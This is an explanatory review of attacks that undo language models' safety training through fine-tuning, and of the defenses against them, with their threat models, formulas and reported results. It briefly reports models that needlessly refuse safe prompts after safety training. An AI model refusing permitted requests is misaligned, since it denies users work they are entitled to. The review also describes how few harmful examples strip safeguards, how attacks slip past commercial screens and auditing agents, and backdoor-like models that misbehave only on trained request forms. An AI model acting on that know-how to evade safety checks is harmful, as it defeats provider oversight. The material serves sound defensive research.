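# Defenses against harmful fine-tuning and what each assumes about the attacker

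## What a threat model for harmful fine-tuning specifies

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model produce harmful output, such as working instructions for a crime that it used to refuse to give. An attacker may do this on purpose, or a customer may do it by accident while teaching the model an ordinary task. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2023, and these depend on the attacker lacking some power, such as the ability to copy the model or choose how long training lasts. A threat model states these limits by specifying the attacker's access, goals, budget and knowledge, as well as what the defender controls.

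### How safety training works, and how little undoes it

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of text, some of it harmful, and then give it safety training. In one common form of safety training, they pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to give the refusals. *Antibody* (2026), a proposal for protecting fine-tuning services, gives the example of a question about bomb-making paired with an apology. In another form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer.

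Training on pairs of requests and answers goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its aim as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's initial weights and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u, and the answer a that the trainer wants. The loss, −log p, is about 6.9 when the model gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.001, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The training program repeatedly calculates a small change to the weights that would lower the loss and applies it.

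The formula has no term for safety. Training with refusals as *a* produces a model that refuses, and training with compliant answers to the same requests pushes it back toward complying.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Attackers can use LoRA too. Lermen and colleagues, cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), used it to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing.

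Qi and colleagues spent far less, under $0.20, to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. They tested it on 330 instructions from 11 prohibited categories, and the share of answers given the worst possible harmfulness grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. On the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, five weight updates on the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless everyday instructions, also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 5.5% to 31.8%. These models are old, but later work has repeated the pattern. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts a case in which 340 examples removed GPT-4's safeguards.

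Researchers only partly understand why so little fine-tuning can undo safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects several explanations, one of which is that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a model that has learned to open with something other than an apology goes on to use the harmful knowledge it already had. Measurements by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, fit this explanation. The team safety-trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then fine-tuned it on harmful data. Its loss rose on the old refusals and fell on harmful answers it had never seen in training. So the model forgets its refusals and regains harmful knowledge at the same time, and a defense can target either effect.

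Harmful fine-tuning can use reward-based training instead of supervised training. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed safety behavior this way, using a single prompt with no sample answer. Developers normally use the same technique to make models better behaved, but the attack changes what earns the reward (Microsoft, 2026). A threat model therefore also has to specify who controls the training objective, meaning the loss or reward that a run optimizes.

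### What the attacker wants, can spend and knows

The attacker objective is the behavior the attacker wants from the model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) names two objectives, removing existing safeguards and training the model further so that it gets better at something harmful. The attacker only needs to stop the model from refusing if it already has the relevant knowledge, but must supply data that teaches any skill it lacks. Most attackers also want the model to stay useful. Under the definition in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026), an attack fails if the model answers harmful requests but has lost its fluency.

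The attack budget is the number of training steps or the amount of data or computing power that the attacker can use. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough harmful data but too little computing power to train a large model from scratch. That limit is easy to defend, but any tighter one needs an argument, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues take this point from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other models.

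Li and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three kinds: knowledge of the task and its data, of the training configuration, and of the defense itself. An attacker who knows the defense and designs the attack around it is called an adaptive attacker. Rosati and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defense to test it against adaptive attacks. For example, they say that if the case for a defense assumes the attacker follows gradients, its designers should test it against another type of optimizer.

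A threat model also specifies whether the attacker or the defender acts last. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the attacker acts last, with access to the finished defense and no deadline. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models with published weights and kept the same attack running for three epochs (passes through the training data). In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, although one defense kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout. In a fine-tuning service, the customer sends data and the provider trains, keeps and serves the model, so the provider can inspect or repair it after the attacker has done everything they can.

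### Four levels of access

The attacker's level of access determines most of the rest of the threat model. The lowest level is data-only access, where the customer uploads examples and the provider chooses the training objective and every setting, and keeps the weights.

One step up, the customer also sets some hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, such as its length and the size of each update (the learning rate). Real services have sat here from early on. In 2023 Qi and colleagues could choose the number of epochs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and nothing else, while OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* page now lists batch size and a learning-rate multiplier as well. (This particular service is on its way out: OpenAI will accept no new self-serve jobs after January 6, 2027.)

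The next level up is a hosted training loop in which the model stays on the provider's machines but the customer chooses the loss. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* page describes this setup in Tinker, the company's training service. The server runs the model on the customer's text and returns the log-probability of each target token. The customer's computer calculates the loss and how it changes with each log-probability, then sends the results back. The server uses them to compute the change to the weights. The provider sees the text and one number per token but never receives the loss function, so it can no longer tell from reading the text what the training will do with it. Fireworks AI documents a similar loop.

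Full weight access is the highest level. The attacker has a copy of the parameters, from an open release or from theft, and can change them in any way, on any machine, for as long as their budget allows. A customer of a hosted loop who can download the trained model also has full weight access once they have downloaded it.

An attacker at one level can do everything that the levels below allow. A defense that holds against an attacker with full weight access would therefore also hold against a data-only attacker with the same aims, budget and knowledge, but the reverse does not follow. Li and colleagues instead divide access by point of entry: poisoned training data, direct changes to weights, malicious adapters that other people download, and the fine-tuning interface of a service. Their scheme suits a survey that also covers attacks on third parties, but it puts every customer of a fine-tuning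 service in one class, whether the customer or the provider chooses the learning rate and the loss.

### Two published threat models

Huang and colleagues describe the attacker that much of the literature assumes. A user uploads a dataset in which a share p of the examples is harmful and the rest are ordinary. The user controls this data but not the training process or hyperparameters. The provider controls everything else, from safety training to deployment, and may filter or alter the upload. The provider also has two datasets of harmful questions for building defenses, one with safe answers and one with harmful answers. The one with harmful answers must not overlap with the attacker's data. Setting p to zero covers the case where harmless data erodes safety.

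The motives are unusual for a security model. Huang and colleagues think accidents are more common than attacks, with users gathering some harmful text and not filtering it out. Their deliberate attacker wants to frame the provider by drawing harmful answers from a model on the provider's servers, so that the company is liable for them. This attacker doesn't need a private copy of the weights, which makes the limits on access less arbitrary than they first look. The limits are still narrow, since they prevent users from setting the number of epochs, which even the 2023 service that Qi and colleagues attacked allowed. *Antibody*, from March 2026, also assumes that the provider fully controls the fine-tuning.

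Rosati and colleagues start with a model the defender no longer controls. Their white-box attacker has the weights and can change the architecture, the loss function and the way the model generates answers. They treat the customer of a fine-tuning service as a separate, black-box case. Neither attacker needs to be stealthy, and the defender decides what counts as harm. However, the paper's formal conditions for a successful defense apply only to supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning or direct editing of weights. A defense could therefore meet every condition without being shown to resist a white-box attacker who chooses a different loss function.

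The two papers thus both discuss defending against harmful fine-tuning but assume very different defenders. Huang and colleagues let the provider intervene at any time, while Rosati and colleagues' white-box defender has only one chance, before release.

### When each family of defense acts

The defenses fall into five families, and each needs the defender to be in control of something at a particular moment.

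| Moment | Family | What the defender does | What the defender must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release or customization | Immunization | Trains the model so that later harmful fine-tuning is slow or ineffective | The model until the handover |
| Before release | Tamper resistance | Builds in protection meant to survive changes by someone who holds the weights, usually up to a stated budget | The model until the handover |
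| At upload | Data moderation | Screens the customer's examples and removes or rejects harmful ones | The data, and whether training starts |
| During training | User-time regularization | Changes the run so that the model stays close to its safe behavior | The training objective and settings |
| After training, before serving | Post-hoc realignment | Repairs the model's safety | The trained weights, and what users receive |

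Data moderation, user-time regularization and post-hoc realignment all require a provider who controls the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with full weight access can skip all three. If the provider hosts the training loop but lets the customer choose the loss, these defenses weaken to different degrees. The provider can still scan the training text and repair the resulting model, but it no longer chooses the objective, on which much of user-time regularization depends. Once the weights are public, only immunization and tamper resistance can still help, because they are applied before release.

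However, the point at which a defense is applied does not reveal which attacker it is meant to stop. Huang and colleagues also sort defenses by stage, and their alignment stage includes both Vaccine, which was built for providers of fine-tuning services, and TAR, which other researchers have tested as a protection for models whose weights anyone can download (open-weight models). They place moderation in the fine-tuning stage and add an earlier stage for filtering the pre-training text. Cost also affects when defenses are applied. A provider could repeat all of safety training after every customer's job, but Huang and colleagues consider this too expensive, and it might make the model worse at the task the customer paid for. Post-hoc methods are therefore meant to repair the model more cheaply.

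### How researchers score a defense

Most papers report two numbers. One, the harmful score, comes from giving the fine-tuned model harmful requests and judging its answers. Some papers use the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags, and others use the average grade that a strong language model gives the answers, from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Qi and colleagues report both the average grade and the share of answers graded 5, which can give different impressions. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the small Llama 2-Chat model averaged 3.58, which sounds moderate, but half its answers were graded 5. Scores from papers with different judges and test questions are not comparable.

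The other number is accuracy on the customer's task, which Huang and colleagues call fine-tune accuracy, such as the share of school mathematics problems solved or of film reviews correctly sorted into positive and negative. It is needed because a provider could get an excellent harmful score by refusing to train at all. A customer who checked only this accuracy could miss harmful fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues mixed more and more harmful examples into a film-review dataset, the harmful score climbed but the accuracy hardly changed.

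When the weights are public, there may be no customer, and the second measurement means something different. Zloczower and colleagues track the general capability of the attacked model because some defenses aim to ruin the model for anyone who trains it on harmful data. In that setting, the defender wants capability to drop, which a provider would consider a drawback.

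## Data moderation: screening what the customer uploads

Data moderation screens customers' examples before training. Those examples are the only thing a data-only attacker controls. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google adopted this kind of screening after researchers published the first fine-tuning attacks.

### From upload to removal or rejection

A moderation classifier, often a language model trained on text that people have labeled harmful or harmless, scores each uploaded example. The provider then either drops the examples that score above a threshold and trains on the rest, or refuses the whole job. A stricter threshold catches more harmful examples but also discards more harmless ones.

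Huang and colleagues tested a classifier released with BeaverTails, a collection of labeled questions and answers. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If a customer uploaded 10,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, about 15 of the 200 harmful examples would pass (200 × 0.0771). The provider would also remove about 357 of the 9,800 harmless examples (9,800 × 0.0364), so roughly two-thirds of the removed examples would be harmless.

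Fifteen harmful examples is more than the ten with which Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. The comparison is loose, because those ten were the entire dataset, while the fifteen would make up only 0.16% of what remains after filtering. But diluting the harmful data doesn't always prevent an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included one that worked with only 1% adversarial data. A larger upload would also leave more harmful examples in the training set, about 154 out of 2,000 at the same error rate.

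Rejecting whole jobs avoids this leak but requires a threshold for how many flags to allow. With these error rates, the classifier would flag 3.6% of a harmless dataset and 5.4% of the one in the example. A provider could act on that gap if all harmless datasets produced false alarms at the same rate, but one about medicine or computer security would probably produce more than a dataset of film reviews would.

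Those rates come from an older classifier and openly harmful text, so they are weak evidence of how a newer screen would perform against an adaptive attacker. Egler and colleagues trained eight attacked models through OpenAI's service, using base models as recent as GPT-4.1, and all eight datasets passed the existing checks. The team picked attacks that were hard to spot, so this result is not an error rate, but it does show that an attacker who planned for a commercial screen could get past it in 2025.

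### Scoring examples by their embeddings

Several research methods replace the classifier's judgment of the text with a signal from the model that the provider is about to train. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally to represent a piece of text. Their method, SAFT, gives example *i* the score

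$$s_i = \langle z_i - \mu,\ v_1 \rangle^2$$

Here z is the example's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the dataset, and v₁ is the direction in which the embeddings spread out most. The term in angle brackets is how far the example lies from the average along that direction. SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold, which Choi and colleagues tune on 100 labeled examples.

SAFT relies on harmful examples being outliers, which requires them to be a minority. In a simplified case, all harmful examples sit at one point and all harmless ones at another, a distance d away. If a share λ of the data is harmful, the average lies λd from the harmless point and (1 − λ)d from the harmful one. Each example's score here equals its squared distance from the average, so at λ = 0.3 the harmful examples score 0.49d² and the harmless ones 0.09d². At λ = 0.5 the scores are equal, and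 above 0.5 SAFT would remove the harmless examples first.

Even when harmful examples are a minority of the data, SAFT separates them poorly from harmless ones. Choi and colleagues tested it on 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful. With the best setting, 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful, and it found 59% of the harmful ones. That works out to about 530 harmful examples removed, 370 left in, and 450 harmless ones lost. Asking a language model directly whether each example was harmful did worse than picking examples at random, although the models in this test were small and date from 2023.

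Filtering still made the trained model somewhat safer. The harmful score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model was 40.9 after training on everything, 37.5 after removing the same number of examples at random, and 29.6 after filtering with SAFT. Removing exactly the examples that people had labeled harmful gave a score of 32.0. Choi and colleagues infer that some examples labeled harmless also damage safety. If so, even a filter that matched the labels perfectly would leave some damaging examples in the data.

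### Scoring examples by their effect on safety

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, try to measure that damage directly. SEAL needs a second dataset of M safe examples, which the provider supplies, and solves one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\, z_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\, z_j)$$

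The inner problem, on the right, trains a model θ on the customer's N examples, each with a weight σ. The outer problem finds the weights that minimize the trained model's loss ℓ on the safe data. In the full version, SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on both datasets and the other on the customer's data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second, learning that example probably conflicts with staying safe, so SEAL lowers its rank. The provider then fine-tunes on the top-ranked examples.

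In the main test, the customer's data held 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept the top 80%. When GPT-4 compared answers to harmful requests, the Llama 3 model trained on SEAL's selection beat a model trained on all the data 69.3% of the time, against 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%. The 20% cut nearly matched the share of unsafe data, which a real provider would not know. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to any filter that removes a fixed proportion.

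Shen and colleagues partly answer this with tests on another model, MerLinite-7B, where safety held up whether they kept 20% or 80% of the data. But when they kept only 20%, choosing at random improved safety by about as much as SEAL did, so the ranking added little there. Training the ranker also took 14 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, while ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset took 16. A company that reuses one dataset only has to train the ranker once, but a fine-tuning service would have to train it again for each customer's dataset.

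### Weighting examples instead of removing them

Hu and colleagues drop the threshold altogether. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) keeps every example but learns how much each should count, while the model trains on the customer's data and the provider's safe examples together. The method is Bayesian because it treats the weights and the model's parameters as unknowns and draws them from a probability distribution that depends on both datasets. In practice, this means ordinary training updates with some random noise added. Leaving out the noise and constant factors, the number wᵢ that sets an example's weight changes by

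$$\Delta w_i \propto -\,\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,\ell_k\Big)$$

where σᵢ is the example's current share of the total weight and ℓᵢ is its loss. If three equally weighted examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, so the third loses weight and the other two gain it. The safe data teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which keeps its loss on harmful answers high and pushes their weights down.

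The reported results are far better than those of the filters. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on film reviews with between 0% and 20% harmful examples mixed in. The average harmful score was 33.6 with no defense during fine-tuning, 10.9 with an immunization method called Booster, and 1.3 with BDS. BDS added less than 2% to the training time. Hu and colleagues also list much higher harmful scores for SAFT, but these are identical to those Choi and colleagues published for a different dataset and training setup, so they don't support a direct comparison.

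Much of this protection comes from the safe data rather than the weighting. When Hu and colleagues removed the safe dataset, the harmful score rose to 77.9 with only 10% harmful data. When they kept it but weighted all examples equally, the score was 11.2 with 30% harmful data, compared with 1.2 for the full method. BDS scored 1.8 when every one of the customer's examples was harmful, so it does not need harmful data to be a minority. But the weights always add up to one, so in a file with no harmless examples, BDS can only shift weight from some harmful examples to others. The safe data presumably provided most of the protection in that test, which used 5,000 safe examples instead of the usual 1,000.

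The finished model also fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which tests for needless refusals. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model, but they don't report that model's score without BDS.

### What screening requires

All these methods require the data to pass through the provider, so they don't constrain someone who trains a downloaded model on their own machine.

The methods also differ in how much the provider must know about or control training. A classifier and SAFT need only the uploaded file, but their results are useful only if training will teach the model to imitate the text. That assumption fails when customers supply their own loss function to a hosted training loop. SEAL ranks examples by their effect under a particular loss, so the provider must know that loss. BDS changes the loss, so the provider must run the training, which makes it similar to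 user-time regularization.

The defenses also differ in how much they need harmful examples to be a minority of the file. SAFT depends on this most directly, and SEAL needs enough good examples to fill whatever share it keeps. A classifier judges each example separately, so it works just as well on a mostly harmful file, and such a file is easy to reject. But the classifier does need the harm to be visible in single examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples or model outputs one at a time is fundamentally limited, because a successful attack can consist entirely of items that look harmless.

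### Auditing the whole job

One reply is to judge the dataset as a whole, together with the model it produced. Egler and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read training examples, request a summary of the full dataset, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can also rewrite the test to follow patterns it finds in the data, which matters because some attacked models behave well unless a request has the form they learned in training. The agent then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks deployment if the score reaches a threshold.

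The team tested this on the eight attacked models and five models fine-tuned on harmless data, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of audits of attacked models that raised an alarm.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
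| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Those three plus summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Audits with the full set of tools caught at least some instances of every attack, including ones that ordinary moderation and safety tests had missed. Combining access to the data with access to the model clearly helps. The exact detection rates are less certain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs. A 1% false-alarm rate is just one false alarm, and allowing it raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%.

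Pooling audits made the results steadier. A lead agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single agent with the same access detected 5.6%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would burden a large service. Suppose one job in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 jobs, an auditor that detects 56.2% of attacks would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and flag about 999 honest customers. Some of these alarms would have a basis, because harmless training can also weaken refusals. In the experiment, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave, which makes it hard to say what counts as a false alarm.

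An adaptive attacker could also target the auditor. The team tried to distract it and failed, but expects that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Li and colleagues give a broader reason to check at several points. Their 2026 experiments paired attacks and defenses from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defense built for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another.

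The provider can also monitor the model's answers once customers are using it, to catch some attacks that the upload screen and the audit missed. Egler and colleagues think this could improve on their results but left it for later work. A monitor that reads one answer at a time has the same weakness as a classifier that reads one training example at a time. Monitoring also works only while the model stays on the provider's servers.

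## User-time regularization: constraining the training run

User-time regularization limits the damage from examples that get past the screen. A provider can penalize distance from the safe model, mix safety examples into the training data, or freeze the parameters that safety seems to depend on.

### Penalizing distance from the safe model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights w to minimize the customer's loss h(w). A proximal term adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the safe weights w₀:

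$$\min_{w}\ h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With a learning rate η, each update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\big(\nabla h(w)+\rho\,(w-w_0)\big)$$

If a single weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the customer's data always gives a gradient of −1, then without the penalty each update adds 0.1 and the weight reaches 10 after 100 updates. With ρ = 1, the first update also adds 0.1, because the weight has not moved yet and so the penalty is zero. The second adds 0.09, the third adds 0.081, and the weight levels off at 1. With ρ = 5, it levels off at 0.2.

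This arithmetic is the same whether the gradient comes from film reviews or bomb-making instructions. If the customer's task needed the weight to reach 0.5 and refusals broke down at 0.8, ρ = 5 would block the task and ρ = 1 would not protect the refusals. A value in between would work, but only because the task in this example requires a smaller change in the weight than breaking the refusals does.

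Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how differently two models behave. Many methods instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token z:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{aligned}})=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(z)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_aligned is the safe model. The divergence is zero when they give identical probabilities. But spreading this penalty evenly over every token works poorly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that a weak penalty of this kind lets the model lose confidence in the tokens that matter most for safety.

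### Protecting the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) concentrated the constraint on the start of the answer because they had evidence that safety training works mainly there. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the team began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens most, and six updates raised its harmful score from 1.5% to 87.9%.

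Their training loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where x is a request from the customer's dataset D, y_t is the t-th token of the wanted answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. When it is small, the formula is almost the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a constant. When it is large, the loss is close to zero once the model gives the token at least as much probability as the safe model did, so training has little left to gain by raising it further.

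The effect is easier to see in the update. The loss multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by

$$c_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}},\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the safe model gives the opening word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001. At the first update r is 1, so c is 1 and the constraint has no effect. Once training has raised the probability to 0.01, r is 10. The multiplier c is then 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5, and 0.02 for β = 2. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. They also derive the loss from a form of reinforcement learning in which β_t weights a KL penalty at each position.

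The experiments tested several regularization strengths on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. One set of runs used 100 harmful examples and nothing else, and another used only school mathematics problems. The harmful score here counts only answers with the worst possible grade.

| Training | Harmful score after harmful examples | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 25.5% |
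| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 for all tokens | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 for all tokens | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 for all tokens | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong for the first five tokens, weak for the rest | 4.6% | 37.4% |

The strongest uniform constraint produced the safest model but left it worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. Concentrating the constraint on five tokens kept most of the safety and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points compared with ordinary training. On a second model, Gemma 1.1 7B, the five-token constraint cut the harmful score from 81.6% to 1.9% without lowering accuracy in mathematics.

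Because the multiplier starts at 1, the first updates are unconstrained, so the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the harmful score after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. After an attack that trained the model to describe itself as completely obedient, the score was 69.6% instead of 8.1%. A provider that adopted the loss but let customers control the start of training could therefore lose much of the protection.

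For accidental damage, the warm-up mattered more than the new loss. Ordinary training on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama 2-Chat's harmful score to 23.4%. The warm-up alone reduced this to 3.8%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 3.2%. Most of the damage in an ordinary run happened within ten updates. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because the model has learned to open helpful answers with a polite phrase, which the customer's examples lack. Correcting that habit takes large changes to the first tokens, and these may disturb the refusals as well.

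The approach barely constrains later tokens, so it assumes that the opening of an answer determines whether the rest is harmful. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* relaxes this assumption slightly. Its method, PACT, constrains tokens identified as important for safety and trains the others mainly on the customer's task.

### Mixing in safety data

Another way to preserve refusals is to keep training the model on safety examples during fine-tuning. If f(w) is the loss on those examples and h(w) is the loss on the user's data, the provider minimizes f(w) + h(w) instead of h(w) alone. Each update combines both gradients, so the weights can move far from their original values as long as the model still refuses.

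In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this method, which later papers call SafeInstr. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions and trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the mixture. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without hurting scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model needlessly refused or hedged on more than half of 50 safe prompts, which included questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

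The wording of the safety data also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained to refuse harmful commands. The experiment did not test an attack, because the everyday instructions were harmless and LLaMA had no earlier safety training to lose. It shows that a few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse while it learns an ordinary task, but not that they can outweigh harmful examples in the same file.

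Mixing also gets expensive, since the amount of safety data has to grow with the customer's dataset. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, reduce the cost by alternating between the two datasets and spending most of the time on the customer's. Lisa repeats two stages:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

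By default, the program takes 100 steps on the safety data, then 900 on the customer's data, and starts again. The penalty in each stage keeps the weights near the point where the previous stage ended. Without it, the long stretch of customer training pulls the model away from what it learned in the short safety stage.

Huang and colleagues safety-trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful answers. The table gives the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

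| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Alternation only | Proximal term only | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 34.9% |
| 5% | 49.1% | 46.0% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| 10% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| 30% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% | 43.6% |
| Average accuracy on film reviews | 95.3% | 95.2% | 87.0% | 94.8% |

The model was not very safe to begin with, so the increase in its harmfulness score over training on clean data is more informative than the score itself. With 10% harmful data, that increase was 17 points under ordinary training and about 5 under Lisa. Most of the protection came from the proximal term, while the alternation restored the accuracy that would have been lost with that term alone.

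A stronger penalty made the model safer with little loss of accuracy on an easy task, sorting film reviews. When 10% of the training data was harmful, raising ρ from 0 to 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0% to 40.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. On school mathematics, Lisa lowered the same Llama 2 model's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% but raised a Mistral model's from 24.3% to 28.0%.

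The paper also proves that, under some assumptions about the losses and if ρ is large enough, the alternation settles at a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel out. This guarantees stable training but does not limit how harmful the resulting model may be. The safety examples and the harmful ones both came from BeaverTails, so a provider whose safety data covered different subjects from the attacker's might see weaker protection.

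Lisa can also reduce the harm from data that a moderation filter misses. In tests where 10% to 100% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the average harmful score was 45.9% with no defense, 39.1% with a moderation filter, 39.9% with Lisa, and 34.2% with both.

Huang and colleagues' survey describes two related methods that use the system prompt. BEA adds safety examples containing a secret trigger, which the provider later inserts into the prompt to elicit refusals. PTST fine-tunes the model with a general prompt and serves it with a safety prompt. Both require the provider to control both the training and the system prompt used when the model is deployed.

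### Freezing or slowing safety-relevant weights

A provider can also restrict which weights change. For weight i, the update becomes

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,m_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}$$

with mᵢ = 0 for a frozen weight, 1 for a free one, and something in between for a slowed one. SPPFT freezes a group of middle layers that its designers found important for safety, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026). ML-LR gives a smaller learning rate to the modules that are less robust. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) also begins by finding the parameters to which safety behavior is most sensitive, but penalizes changes to them.

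The evidence for freezing is mixed. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified neurons critical to safety, froze different fractions of them, and fine-tuned the model on the harmless Alpaca data. Freezing preserved safety only when the fine-tuning data had ten examples and more than half of these neurons were frozen. One explanation is that training builds new routes around the frozen neurons. Since harmless data was enough to get around the freezing, a deliberate attacker could presumably do so easily.

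*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) suggests that restricting the directions in weight space that affect safety would also restrict ordinary learning, because no set of directions affects safety alone. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) similarly argues that freezing parameters limits how well a model can adapt to the customer's task.

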